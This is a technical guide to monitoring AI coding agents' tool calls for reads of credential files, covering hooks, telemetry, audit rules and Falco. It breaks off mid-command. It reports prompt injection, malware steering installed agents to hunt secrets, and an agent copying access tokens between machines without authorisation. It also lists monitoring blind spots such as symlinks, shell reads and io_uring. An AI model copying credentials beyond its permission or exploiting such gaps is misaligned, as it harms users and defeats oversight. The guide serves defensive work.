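# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls for access to credential files

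## Tool calls, credential files and security logs

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, the program performs it, and the model reads the result before choosing the next. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal on a developer's computer, where they edit files and run commands. That computer usually also holds SSH keys, cloud access keys and passwords, many of them in plain text files at well-known locations. An agent that can read the project it works on can usually read those files too. Monitoring the agent means recording its actions, searching the record for reads of files that hold secrets, and having someone investigate the matches.

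Monitoring is difficult because agents often have a good reason to access credential files. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a script that deploys an application to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and has started failing with a permission error. While working on the script, the agent might read `~/.aws/credentials`, the file in the developer's home directory where AWS's command-line tools store access keys. The read looks the same whether the agent was checking that the account named in the script exists or was led to the file by text planted in the repository.

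### The agent loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the cycle as OpenAI built it for Codex CLI. The agent assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one action such as reading a file, running a shell command or querying a service. The model only produces text. The agent program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

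In Bolin's example, a user wants a diagram added to a README file. The model's request is a short structured record containing the tool name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`), the working directory and an identifier. The output comes back in a second record with the same identifier. The exchange would have the same form if the command read `~/.aws/credentials` instead.

The tool call's output is added to the prompt, so the file's contents go wherever the model runs. With a hosted model, even a well-meant read sends the secret off the machine. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request, so it would send the access keys again at each later step until the agent condenses its history.

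Many of the tools an agent uses come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol. Codex's sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, but Bolin notes that it covers only Codex's own shell tool. An MCP server has to enforce its own limits.

Outside such sandboxes, the agent can normally open any file its user can open. Operating systems grant file access by user account, and an agent runs under the account of the person who started it, as do any programs the agent starts. The usual protection on `~/.aws/credentials` lets only the owner read the file, which doesn't stop an agent running under the owner's account. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026) examined Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI for the security firm Sysdig in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*. They report that these agents typically run with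 the user's full permissions, and that their only restraints are their own safety controls, which a user can switch off with a command-line flag.

They also recorded a session at the level of system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system's kernel. In ten seconds, the agent went through the loop five times, and the kernel logged 64 program launches and several outbound connections. The developer saw only one reply on screen, so detecting this activity requires a log.

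### What the files unlock

A credential file is any file that holds a secret which grants access. Attackers' own target lists are a fair guide to the ones that matter. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, takes apart a piece of malware that went after GitHub tokens, the npm configuration file, private SSH keys and `.env` files. Hernández and Lo Prete add the folders in which agents keep their own tokens. With the common cloud files included, the inventory for a developer's machine looks roughly like this:

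| File or folder | What it holds | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.aws/credentials` | AWS access keys | Whatever the key's owner may do in AWS, such as reading storage or starting servers |
| `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Private SSH keys | Servers and Git repositories that accept the matching public key |
| `~/.npmrc` | A token for the npm package registry | Private packages, and often the right to publish under the owner's name |
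| `.env` in a project folder | Passwords and keys for one application | That application's databases and outside services |
| `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` | The GitHub command-line tool's token, unless the system keychain holds it | The owner's repositories, private ones included |
| `~/.kube/config` | Certificates or tokens for Kubernetes | The clusters that run a company's software |
| `~/.claude/`, `~/.codex/`, `~/.gemini/` | The agents' API tokens, settings and session data | The owner's account with the model provider, past conversations and sometimes billing |

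Security teams' standard label for the theft of such secrets is T1552, "Unsecured Credentials". It comes from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. T1552.001 covers files, and MITRE's *Credentials In Files* defines it as searching local file systems and remote file shares for insecurely stored credentials. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* adds that an attacker can use the contents of a file to log in without copying the file anywhere. A rule that detects only copies or uploads will miss this.

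A T1552 tag on an alert classifies the event but doesn't establish whether anyone did wrong, because the label describes what an adversary does and the deployment example may not involve an adversary. Monitoring file paths also cannot catch access to secrets that aren't stored in files. For example, AWS's *Unsecured Credentials* lists a sibling technique, T1552.005, for the metadata service from which programs on a cloud server can fetch keys over the network.

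The damage comes after a credential file is read, but monitoring focuses on the read mostly because the later steps are hard to tell from ordinary work. A valid key produces a valid sign-in, as Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* points out, so controls built to detect failed logins raise no alert. The article describes an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed, in which an attacker's agent found a leaked secret on public GitHub, signed in with it and was pulling data from a store of further secrets five minutes after its search began. That secret came from a public repository, but a key read from a file on a laptop would work the same way.

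### From event to alert

Large organisations usually send logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) platform rather than reading them on the machines that produce them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines a SIEM as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data, then correlates it using rules, filters and a baseline of normal activity.

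When an agent reads `~/.aws/credentials`, a component on the laptop, in the agent or in the operating system, writes an event with the time, machine, user account, program and path. An audit log is a chronological record of such events, kept for later inspection. A forwarding program sends each event to the SIEM, which parses it and maps its fields to common names, so that "path" from one source and "filename" from another end up in the same column. A detection rule, which is a stored query, then runs over the new events. It might match every event in which the path ends in `.aws/credentials` and the program is a known agent. A match raises an alert, and an analyst opens it and looks up what the same account did in the minutes before and after. Because the logs are in one place, the analyst doesn't have to log in to each machine to collect them, a benefit that the Australian Signals Directorate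 (2025) singles out.

Each stage can lose the event. If no component recorded the read, or the parser dropped the path, no rule will match. Many rules also run on a schedule, so they can fire too late. In the intrusion Microsoft described, a rule that ran every five minutes could easily have fired after the data had begun to leave.

### How a harmful read comes about

Malware can use an agent that the victim has already installed. On 26 August 2025, in an attack now known as s1ngularity, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner (2025) says in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, that the packages were live for four hours. Kurmi's figure is five hours and twenty minutes, which includes the hour or so between npm removing the packages and the maintainers cutting off the compromised account.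 Once installed, the packages took tokens directly from the machine. They also started any copy of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q that they found and told it to search the disk for more sensitive files.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the attack publicly exposed the secrets of more than 1,700 users, and that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had taken the leaked files down. Ordinary code did most of the harm, and the agents contributed rather little. About half the victims had an agent installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and default limits on which folders Gemini may enter blocked almost a quarter of those sent to Gemini. The agents' searches led to stolen data in fewer than a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 files taken that way held fewer than 100 distinct working secrets,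 compared with more than 2,000 in the whole leak.

Those figures offer little reassurance, because they describe the models and default settings of August 2025. They also don't show that the agents located the files while the malware collected them, which matters to anyone writing detection rules. An alert on agents that open credential files could have failed to fire, but a record of the tool calls should have contained a search across the whole home directory.

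A second route is prompt injection, in which someone tries to steer an agent by placing text where the agent will read it. This is possible because models receive their instructions and the material they work on through the same channel. Hernández and Lo Prete describe the lack of any robust separation between the two as a structural property of current designs. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* reports a demonstration from the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. The researchers planted misleading text in the issues and pull requests of a fake code repository. When a user made a routine request to deal with those items, the agent ran the attackers' code with the user's access. The coding tool Cursor recognised and refused a blunt version of the attack, but a subtler version succeeded.

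This was a laboratory exercise that aimed to take control of the whole machine, including its credential files. Hernández and Lo Prete cite a closer match, an attack on Cursor documented by the firm Backslash Security. A malicious MCP server injected instructions, and a shell command then sent credentials out. Models have since become harder to fool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model at the time, scored 0.910 out of 1 for robustness to known attacks delivered through search results and function calls, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1. The newer model still fails in some cases, and an attacker may keep trying.

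The third kind of case needs no attacker and is the most like the deployment script. The same system card describes an incident from OpenAI's internal use of Sol. A job on a remote machine could not read its cloud files, and the user had asked the agent to keep the pipeline running. The agent searched hidden credential caches on the local machine, copied a file of access tokens and two cache files to the remote one, and restarted the job. Nobody had authorised it to move credentials between machines. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and to treating anything the user has not plainly forbidden as allowed. It found seriously unwanted actions more often in Sol than in its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but describes the absolute rates as low.

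METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reason to think that logs would help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, collected 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, for a report covering February and March 2026. None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 incidents if applied. The sample is biased in favor of monitoring because it could not include incidents that nobody noticed. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

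### One read, two forms

The agent with the broken deployment script can read `~/.aws/credentials` in two ways. It can call a file-reading tool, which puts the path in its own field of the tool call, and the agent's own process opens the file. Or it can run `cat ~/.aws/credentials` through its shell tool, which puts the path inside a longer command string, and a separate, short-lived program opens the file. The model receives the same keys either way. A rule that checks the path field of the file-reading tool will miss the shell command, and a rule that searches commands for the path will miss a script that opens the file without spelling out its name.

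This is why people disagree about where to record. Hernández and Lo Prete want to record in the kernel, because a manipulated agent may switch off controls that run inside its own process, and because every file read passes through the kernel, whichever tool requested it. Their employer sells this type of monitoring, though their argument doesn't depend on that. They also concede that the injection itself happens inside the model, where the kernel can't record it. A record made in the agent, for instance by a hook that passes each tool call to an outside program, can tie the read to the user's request and the steps before it. In the operating system, by contrast, Gemini CLI appears as just another script running under Node, an interpreter that much other software also uses.

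People disagree just as much about which reads should trigger an alert. Some would flag every read of a listed path, accepting that many will be harmless, while others would flag only reads that depart from the normal pattern for that user or agent. The second approach requires establishing a normal pattern, but an agent's behaviour changes with each prompt. Opening AWS credentials may be normal for an agent asked to fix an AWS deployment, but would be odd for one asked to correct spelling. Hernández and Lo Prete have so far settled for fixed rules, and describe behavioural profiling as promising but still an open problem.

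## Recording tool calls inside the agent

To carry out a tool call, an agent program needs the tool's name, the arguments, the session, and any approval requirement. Very little of this information reaches the operating system. The main argument for recording tool calls inside the agent is therefore that only the agent can connect a read of `~/.aws/credentials` to what the developer typed a minute earlier.

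OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex within the company, argues that conventional security logs mostly show what happened and leave defenders to work out why. When an endpoint sensor (security software that reports process, file and network events on a computer) raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent checks the Codex logs for the original request, tool calls, approvals and results. It then gives the security team an assessment of whether the event looks like expected behaviour, an innocent mistake or something to escalate. OpenAI doesn't report how often these assessments are correct, and it has a commercial interest in promoting Codex.

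In the deployment example, only the steps around the read of the credentials file distinguish a harmless read from a suspicious one. Suppose the developer asked for a fix to a permission error, and the log shows that the agent read the script, ran it, got an "access denied" message from AWS and then opened the credentials file. An analyst could probably close that alert in a minute. Now suppose the developer asked for a summary of open issues, and the agent fetched one issue, opened the credentials file and ran `curl`. An analyst would have reason to investigate that read.

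An administrator can record an agent's tool calls by attaching a script to the agent's hooks or by turning on the vendor's built-in telemetry.

### Logging with hooks

Hooks run an outside program at set points in the agent's loop, and Anthropic's documentation sets out the sequence for Claude Code. An event fires, such as `PreToolUse` before a tool call or `PostToolUse` after it. Claude Code checks the event against a matcher, a pattern that limits the hook to certain tools. If the event matches, Claude Code starts the hook's command and writes a JSON record, a piece of structured text, to the command's standard input. For the file-reading variant of the running example, the record would look roughly like this:

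```json
{
  "session_id": "7c1e",
  "cwd": "/Users/dana/shop",
  "permission_mode": "default",
  "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse",
  "tool_name": "Read",
  "tool_use_id": "toolu_01A",
  "tool_input": { "file_path": "/Users/dana/.aws/credentials" }
}
```

The script reads this record, adds missing details such as the time and machine name, and appends one line to a file on disk. A forwarding program, or shipper, follows that file and sends each new line to the SIEM. This split keeps the script short and fast. If the network fails, the lines stay on disk and the agent keeps running.

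A complete log needs both `PreToolUse`, which captures the attempt even if someone then refuses it, and `PostToolUse`, which captures the result. The same hooks work everywhere Claude Code runs, which Anthropic lists as the terminal, editor extensions, the desktop app and cloud sessions.

OpenAI copied much of this design for Codex, including the event names. OpenAI's *Hooks* lists the fields a hook script receives, including the session, working directory, tool name, call identifier and tool input. Codex launches all matching hooks at the same time, so a logging hook still starts even if another hook blocks the call.

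The list of tools covered by Codex's hooks includes the shell, file edits and MCP tools, but no file-reading tool. In Bolin's example, Codex read the README by running `cat` in the shell. When a Codex agent opens `~/.aws/credentials`, the recorded tool call will therefore usually contain a command string but no path field.

As of May 2026, OpenAI's documentation also stated that the hooks intercepted only simple shell calls and that coverage of the newer `unified_exec` shell mechanism was incomplete. Codex normally reads credential files through the shell, so the hooks could miss some of those reads. Coverage may have improved since. The same documentation listed asynchronous hooks as unsupported, but by August, Vaughan (2026) reported in *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* that Codex had them. Running a few test reads can help show what the installed version catches.

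Asynchronous hooks suit logging because the agent doesn't wait for the script to finish. An ordinary hook can hold up the agent until the hook times out, which happens after 600 seconds in Codex unless the administrator sets a shorter limit.

Codex also has a safeguard that can stop a logging hook from running. A user must review and trust each hook before it runs, and Codex ties that trust to a hash of the hook's definition. If an administrator changes the definition, Codex skips the hook until the user approves it again. Codex shows a warning at start-up, but it is easy to ignore. Hooks that a company distributes as managed configuration avoid this problem because Codex treats them as trusted, and users can't disable them from the hook browser.

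### Built-in telemetry in Claude Code and Codex

Both agents can also send their own event logs over the network, with no script involved. They use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting logs, metrics and traces from software. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documents the settings for Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* those for Codex. Neither agent exports anything to the company's own log server until someone configures it:

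| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| To switch it on | Set `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER=otlp`, then give a protocol and an address | Name an exporter and an address in the `[otel]` section of `config.toml` |
| Approval of a call | `claude_code.tool_decision` | `codex.tool_decision` |
| Result of a call | `claude_code.tool_result` | `codex.tool_result` |
| User's request | `claude_code.user_prompt`, with only the length of the text by default | `codex.user_prompt`, with only the length of the text by default |
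| To include the request's text | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1` | `log_user_prompt = true` |
| Output of a tool | Not in the log events, apart from its size | A snippet in `codex.tool_result` |

For credential files, the most important setting is `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1`. Claude Code leaves tool arguments out of its events unless the administrator sets it. Without it, the event for the running example records that the `Read` tool succeeded, how long it took and how many bytes went in and out, but not the path. No rule can then match a read of `~/.aws/credentials` without also matching a read of the README, and the company can't search past events for access to credential files.

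With the setting on, Claude Code records shell commands in full in `tool_parameters`, on both the approval event and the result event. It records file paths in `tool_input`, which exists only on the result event and cuts off any value longer than 512 characters. Because a refused call never produces a result, a refused attempt to read the credentials file appears to leave no path in the telemetry. Analysts would want to know about that attempt, and a `PreToolUse` hook would record it.

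Other settings record more than this monitoring needs. `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT=1` adds each tool's input and output to Claude Code's traces, so if the agent reads a credential file, the keys are copied into the monitoring system. The output snippet in Codex's result event could also expose keys this way if the agent runs `cat` on the file.

Claude Code gives every event that follows from one user message the same `prompt.id`, so a search for that ID returns the request, the calls to the model and the tool results. Claude Code also numbers its events, but the numbering restarts with each new process, so a resumed session can contain the same number twice. Anthropic recommends sorting events by time and using the number only to break ties.

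The events are less reliable for identifying the user. If the developer has signed in with a Claude account, each event includes an email address. If Claude Code connects with a plain API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only a random identifier for the installation and one for the session, so the administrator has to add the user's name as a custom attribute. A filter limited to `claude-code` would also miss sessions started from the Code tab of the desktop app, which are recorded as `claude-code-desktop`.

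Claude Code sends its log events every five seconds by default, which is quick enough for most alerting. Codex sends its events in batches, with any remaining events sent when it shuts down. Pydantic, whose Logfire service can receive these events, tells users testing the connection to exit Codex normally so that pending data is sent. A session that crashes, or that someone kills because the agent is misbehaving, may lose its last few events.

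Codex ignores any `[otel]` section in a project's own configuration file, so a hostile repository can't redirect the log. Claude Code lets a company specify the log's destination in managed settings, and removes conflicting addresses that a developer has set. But a developer can still turn log export off unless the company also puts the setting that enables it in managed settings.

### One record, field by field

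The same facts have different names in hooks and telemetry, and the names also vary between agents. A team that wants one set of detection rules therefore needs a common record format. The table below shows a workable one, with the Claude Code source for each field and the values for both variants of the deployment example.

| Field | Source in Claude Code | File-reading tool | Shell tool |
|---|---|---|---|
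| Time | Event timestamp, or the hook script's clock | `2026-10-05T09:14:31Z` | `2026-10-05T09:14:31Z` |
| User | `user.email`, or the login name | `dana@example.com` | `dana@example.com` |
| Host | Hook script, or a custom attribute | `macbook-dana` | `macbook-dana` |
| Agent | `service.name` | `claude-code` | `claude-code` |
| Session | `session.id` | `7c1e` | `7c1e` |
| Call identifier | `tool_use_id` | `toolu_01A` | `toolu_01B` |
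| Tool | `tool_name` | `Read` | `Bash` |
| Arguments | `tool_input` or `tool_parameters` | `/Users/dana/.aws/credentials` | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` |
| Resolved path | Hook script | `/Users/dana/.aws/credentials` | Empty |
| Approval source | `source` in the approval event | `user_temporary` | `config` |
| Outcome | `success` in the result event | `true` | `true` |

Each mechanism omits part of the record. Anthropic's sample hook input includes the permission mode but not who approved the call. The telemetry includes the approval, but its documented fields include neither the machine's name nor a resolved path. Both carry the same `tool_use_id`, so a SIEM can join the two.

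The resolved path is the file's full location after the script has expanded `~`, applied the working directory and followed any symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. It should have its own field because the path in the arguments can be misleading. For example, a repository might contain a link named `config/settings.ini` that leads to `~/.aws/credentials`. If the agent asked for `config/settings.ini`, a rule that searched the arguments for `.aws` would find no match. The lookup has to happen on the laptop, where a hook script can follow the link, because a SIEM that receives the event later has no access to it.

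The path field stays empty for the shell variant. If a script guesses the path from the command, the guess belongs in a separate field whose name marks it as a guess. The script would be right about a simple command like `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, but it can be wrong when a command builds the path from variables or changes directory partway through.

The approval source only partly explains why a call was allowed. `user_temporary` means the developer answered "yes" at a prompt, either for this call alone or, with file reads, possibly for the rest of the session. `config` means Claude Code decided without asking. The reason could be an allow rule in the developer's settings, company policy, the permission mode or a grant from earlier in the same session, and the event doesn't indicate which. If a developer in an interactive session approves file reads for the rest of the session, Claude Code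 logs that approval as `user_temporary` and the later reads it covers as `config`. Claude Code also logs changes of permission mode as separate events, which helps an analyst work out the reason behind a `config` decision.

OpenAI describes a Codex mode in which a second agent, rather than a person, reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox and approves those it considers low-risk, or those the user has sufficiently authorised. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a change to Codex's source code, gives these approvals the value `automated_reviewer` to distinguish them from `user` and `config`. A common record should preserve this distinction, because another model's approval is a poor reason to close an alert.

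OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for generative AI should make this translation work unnecessary, but so far they help only a little. Anthropic identifies five of Claude Code's trace attributes as following the conventions. Four describe the request to the model, such as `gen_ai.request.model`. The fifth, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, holds the same value as `tool_use_id`, so it is a sensible name for the call identifier in a common record. But these attributes belong to the traces, a beta feature that is off by default. The log events that record approvals and results use Anthropic's own names, and Codex's events use OpenAI's. Anthropic also doesn't identify Claude Code's attributes for the file path and the approval source as following the conventions, so for now a team has to choose those names itself.

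### Elastic's deployment

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company used the hooks in Cursor to record what its developers' agent did. Elastic, which sells a search engine and security software built on it, had given hundreds of developers an agent that could run commands on their laptops, then realised it had no record of the agent's actions. In the first two months after the rollout in May 2026, it logged more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

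The collector is a shell script of about 280 lines with no dependencies. It reads the JSON record from Cursor, works out whether the agent was running in the editor or on the command line, and appends a line to a daily log file. Elastic's own endpoint software, which was already on every machine, sends the lines to the company's central store. The script deletes local copies after 30 days. It records commands, paths and tool names but not prompts, model responses or file contents. This made the project easier to explain to the engineers, but it also means Elastic can't look up the user's original request, which is where OpenAI's triage begins.

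Cursor's only event for file reads is `beforeReadFile`, which pauses the read until the hook responds. Elastic wanted to observe reads without blocking them, so its script returns an approval before writing to the log. Cursor also fails open by default, so the action goes ahead if the hook crashes without responding. As a result, a bug in the collector can lose a log line but doesn't leave a developer waiting.

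Elastic had to redesign its log format. The first version put the user's identity and the original record from Cursor on each line and left the rest to the search software. The data was nested up to three levels deep, in a structure that varied by event. A shell command could be in `raw.tool_input.command` for one kind of event and in `raw.command` for another, so every query had to allow for both. Elastic rewrote the script to copy the fields it wanted to search, such as the command, the file path and the MCP server, to the top level of each line. This made it much simpler to search for credential files. The script also kept the original record, so when Cursor updates added new fields, the log captured them from the start.

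Elastic lost the most time to two rollout faults that would be easy to repeat. First, Cursor reads its hook configuration only when it starts. Elastic's management tools reported success on every machine, but no events arrived because developers had left Cursor running. Elastic changed its tooling to detect a running copy and ask the user to restart it. Second, Cursor splits the hook's command at spaces, so a script stored under macOS's `Application Support` folder never ran, although the deployment dashboard again showed success. The obvious precaution is to have the agent perform a known action on each machine and check that the event arrives.

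Elastic had no management tool for Linux workstations, so it used Cursor's administration console, which can push a hook command to every client enrolled in the company's account but can't push files. Elastic therefore compressed the whole script and embedded it in the command. When a hook fires, the command checks whether the right version of the script is present, installs it if necessary and runs it.

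Despite the title, the 13 million events represent fewer than 13 million tool calls. Elastic registered its script to run before and after each shell command, and also after any successful tool call, so one command can produce three events. The total averages roughly 200 events per machine per day over the two months, which is a modest load for a SIEM.

File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised Elastic's team. Anyone who monitors only shell commands would therefore likely miss most of the files an agent opens, at least in Cursor, which has a separate tool for reading files. The ratio would probably be quite different for Codex. Nearly a fifth of the events came from Cursor's command-line version, far more than Elastic had expected from the number of installations.

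The deployment shows that a small team can collect these records from a large fleet without interfering with developers' work. Elastic does not report how many harmful reads the log revealed, so the deployment provides little evidence about detection.

### MCP servers

A call to an MCP server runs code outside the agent, in a program that somebody else wrote. For example, instead of opening the credentials file itself, Dana's agent might call a tool named `check_deployment`, with the argument `production`, on a server that her team installed. The server opens `~/.aws/credentials`, signs a request to AWS and returns a line of text about missing permissions. The agent's log will contain the tool's name, the argument and perhaps the outcome, but not the path of the credentials file.

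The agent's side of an MCP call is fairly easy to record. Codex's hooks receive the full arguments of each call, and a matcher can pick out a single tool on a single server. By default, Claude Code's telemetry replaces the names of tools on user-configured servers with `mcp_tool`, so calls to those tools all look the same. Turning on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` adds the server, tool and arguments to the events. Claude Code also logs when a server connects, disconnects or fails to connect.

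Each server's author decides how to log what the server does with a call, so logs range from careful to nonexistent. Claude Code doesn't pass its OpenTelemetry settings to the servers it starts, so even a server that can export events needs its own configuration. If tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic, each request to a server reached over HTTP carries a trace identifier. If the server logs that identifier, its records share a key with Claude Code's.

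Elastic's log showed more than 300 different MCP servers in use, 86% of them used by only one or two people. Before the hooks were in place, its list included only the servers people remembered to mention. A company that relied on each server's developer to log tool calls would have to review the logging of all these programs, which isn't realistic for a security team. The inventory is still valuable, because a server with access to cloud credentials and only one user is a reasonable place to start asking questions.

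### Actions the agent doesn't declare

The problem with MCP servers is one case of a general limit. The agent records the action it requests, but a program it starts may do other things that the agent doesn't record. After Dana's agent repairs the deployment script, it will probably run `./deploy.sh` to test it. The script calls AWS's command-line tool, which opens `~/.aws/credentials` every time it runs. The agent's log will include the `./deploy.sh` command but not the access to the credentials file.

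The agent's log omits a command-line tool's routine read of the credential file, which is arguably convenient when the work is harmless. The tool uses the keys without printing them, so they never reach the model. The log does include the agent's direct reads of the file, which expose the keys to the model. The agent's log alone would mostly be enough for an analyst who cares mainly about secrets reaching the model.

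The log also doesn't show what malicious code does once it is running. If the agent installs a poisoned package, the log will show `npm install`, but not the package copying every credential file on the disk. In the s1ngularity attack, ordinary code of this kind took most of the secrets. An agent can also hide a read by writing a short Python program that opens the file and then running it. The path may appear in the arguments of the call that writes the program, where a hook script would receive it, but Claude Code's telemetry could cut it off because each value is limited to 512 characters.

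The record also covers only the agents that someone has configured. Hooks that Elastic distributes through Cursor's console don't reach a developer who has signed in with a personal account. A developer with administrator rights can delete the hook configuration or edit the script. Hernández and Lo Prete's objection also applies here, because an agent that runs with the user's full permissions may be able to change those files if the user owns them. Elastic accepts this and looks for machines that stay active after their hook events stop. To find agents that never had hooks, it recommends comparing the log with a separate inventory of installed software. Without that inventory, a laptop running an unconfigured copy of Gemini CLI looks the same in the SIEM as one on which nobody uses an agent.

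## Recording file access at the operating system

An unconfigured copy of Gemini CLI sends no events to the SIEM, but it still has to open files through system calls to the kernel, because ordinary programs have no direct access to the disk. A recorder in the kernel can therefore log the read of `~/.aws/credentials` whether the agent used its file-reading tool, ran `cat`, started a deployment script or installed a poisoned package. The main argument for recording at this layer is that the record doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions.

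The second argument is that only an administrator can change the kernel's audit rules, whereas Dana's account may own the hook script. This largely answers Hernández and Lo Prete's objection to controls inside the agent's own process. An agent running under her account can't switch the rules off unless it can also get administrator rights, for example because she lets it use `sudo` without a password.

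Coverage is probably the stronger argument for recording file access at the operating system for now. METR found no agent that had effectively disabled a monitor, whereas the s1ngularity attack relied mostly on code that an agent's log wouldn't cover.

### What happens when a program opens a file

When an agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` on Linux, the shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory and starts `cat`, which makes the `openat` system call with the path and a flag for read access. The kernel follows any symbolic links, checks that the user's account may read the file, and returns a number called a file descriptor. `cat` passes that number to the `read` system call, which copies the file's contents into `cat`'s memory. macOS works much the same way, and Windows returns a "handle" instead of a file descriptor.

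Most recorders log when a program opens a file but not its `read` calls, because a program may call `read` thousands of times for one large file, and each call contains the file descriptor but no path. The rules file for Falco, an open-source security sensor, excludes `read` calls and treats opening a file for reading as a close substitute. An open event proves only that a program opened the file with permission to read it, but the difference between opening and reading rarely matters for a credential file a few lines long.

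### Linux audit rules

Linux has an audit system in the kernel. An administrator loads a set of rules, the kernel compares system calls with them, and a background program, `auditd`, writes the matches to a log. Two rules cover Dana's AWS and SSH folders:

```
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/dana/.aws -F perm=r -F key=cred-read
-a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/dana/.ssh -F perm=r -F key=cred-read
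```

The `dir` field covers a folder and everything below it, `perm=r` selects read access, and `key` adds a label to search for later. A machine that also runs 32-bit programs needs the same rules with `arch=b32`. Many older guides use a shorter form that begins with `-w`, but *audit.rules(7)* (Grubb, 2023) describes it as deprecated because it slows the system down.

The command `ausearch -k cred-read -i` retrieves the events. Each one includes the time, path, result, program, process ID, parent process ID and command line, although the kernel truncates long command lines. It also includes the user IDs of the account the program is running as and the account that originally logged in. The login ID stays the same when Dana uses `sudo`, so an analyst can trace a read by root to her.

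The rules match a file by its inode, the number the kernel uses to identify it, so a read of `~/.aws/credentials` through a symbolic link such as `config/settings.ini` still matches.

However, the rules don't accept wildcards, according to a manual excerpt on the Linux Audit mailing list, so each home directory needs its own rule. A single rule for `/home` would log every source file that a compiler opens there, and it wouldn't cover other file systems mounted under `/home`. Elastic's prebuilt detection rule *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* comes with audit rules for the root account's keys but not for users' home directories, so it wouldn't catch the read of Dana's file.

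Watching two small folders should produce a manageable number of events, though more than Dana might expect. AWS's command-line tool opens the credentials file whenever it needs the keys stored there. An SSH connection typically opens a configuration file, a list of known servers and at least one key, so a single `git fetch` can produce several events. Replacing `dir` with `path` limits a rule to one private key. An administrator can run `aureport --start this-week --key --summary` to see which rules produce the most events.

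The kernel can lose events if they arrive faster than `auditd` can process them. By default, the kernel reports the loss and keeps running. A stricter setting halts the machine instead. *auditctl* suggests this setting for secure environments, but few developers would accept it on a laptop.

Linux also has an interface called io_uring, which lets a program queue file operations in shared memory instead of making a separate system call for each one. This is an exception to the claim that every file access has its own system call, and the two rules above don't cover it. The audit system has a separate filter for it:

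```
-a always,io_uring -S openat,openat2 -F key=cred-read-uring
```

This rule logs every file that a program opens through io_uring, so it could produce many irrelevant entries on machines with software that relies on it.

### Falco and eBPF

eBPF is a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel, which checks them for safety before they start. A sensor can attach these programs to system calls and pass the details to an ordinary program for analysis. Falco, which Sysdig originally created, works this way. An administrator could add this rule to the folder `/etc/falco/rules.d`:

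```yaml
- rule: Credential folder read
  desc: A program opened a file in an AWS or SSH folder
  condition: >
    open_read and
    (fd.name contains "/.aws/" or fd.name contains "/.ssh/")
  output: >
    Credential file opened | file=%fd.name user=%user.name
    process=%proc.name exe=%proc.exepath command=%proc.cmdline
    parent=%proc.pname grandparent=%proc.aname[2]
  priority: NOTICE
```

`open_read` is a named condition from Falco's own rules. The copy of those rules in OpenStack's documentation defines it as an `open` or `openat` call that requests read access to a regular file. Because the rule searches for part of a path, it covers every home directory on the machine. Its output also includes the names of the parent and grandparent programs, whereas a Linux audit event gives only the parent's process ID.

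Falco's *Default Rules* include a rule that matches when a program other than the usual SSH tools opens a file in an SSH folder. The rule doesn't cover AWS keys, and Falco doesn't load it by default because the project classes it as "incubating" rather than stable. The rule's description suggests limiting it to interactive access to reduce alerts. That could exclude an agent's reads, because agents often run commands without a terminal attached.

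Falco has to process file opens across the whole machine before its rules discard most of them. The rule above might produce only a few alerts a day, but a large software build can open thousands of files in a short time, and Falco drops events if it falls behind. Falco also generally checks the path the program requested, so access through a symbolic link with a harmless name could evade its rule but would match one in Linux audit. Sensors attached to the ordinary system calls may also miss files opened through io_uring.

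The Falco team has also begun applying its rules to agents' tool calls in Prempti, an experimental project described in CNCF's *Introducing Prempti* (2026).

### Endpoint Security on macOS

Apple's interface for recording file access is Endpoint Security, which sends a stream of events to security software. It replaced several older mechanisms, including the OpenBSM audit trail, which many guides to auditing on Macs still describe. In Apple's 2022 conference talk *What's new in Endpoint Security*, an engineer said the company would remove OpenBSM in a future version of macOS.

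Since macOS Ventura, an administrator has been able to view these events without writing software, using a command-line tool called `eslogger`. This command shows files that programs open for reading in any user's AWS or SSH folder:

```
sudo eslogger open | jq -c 'select(
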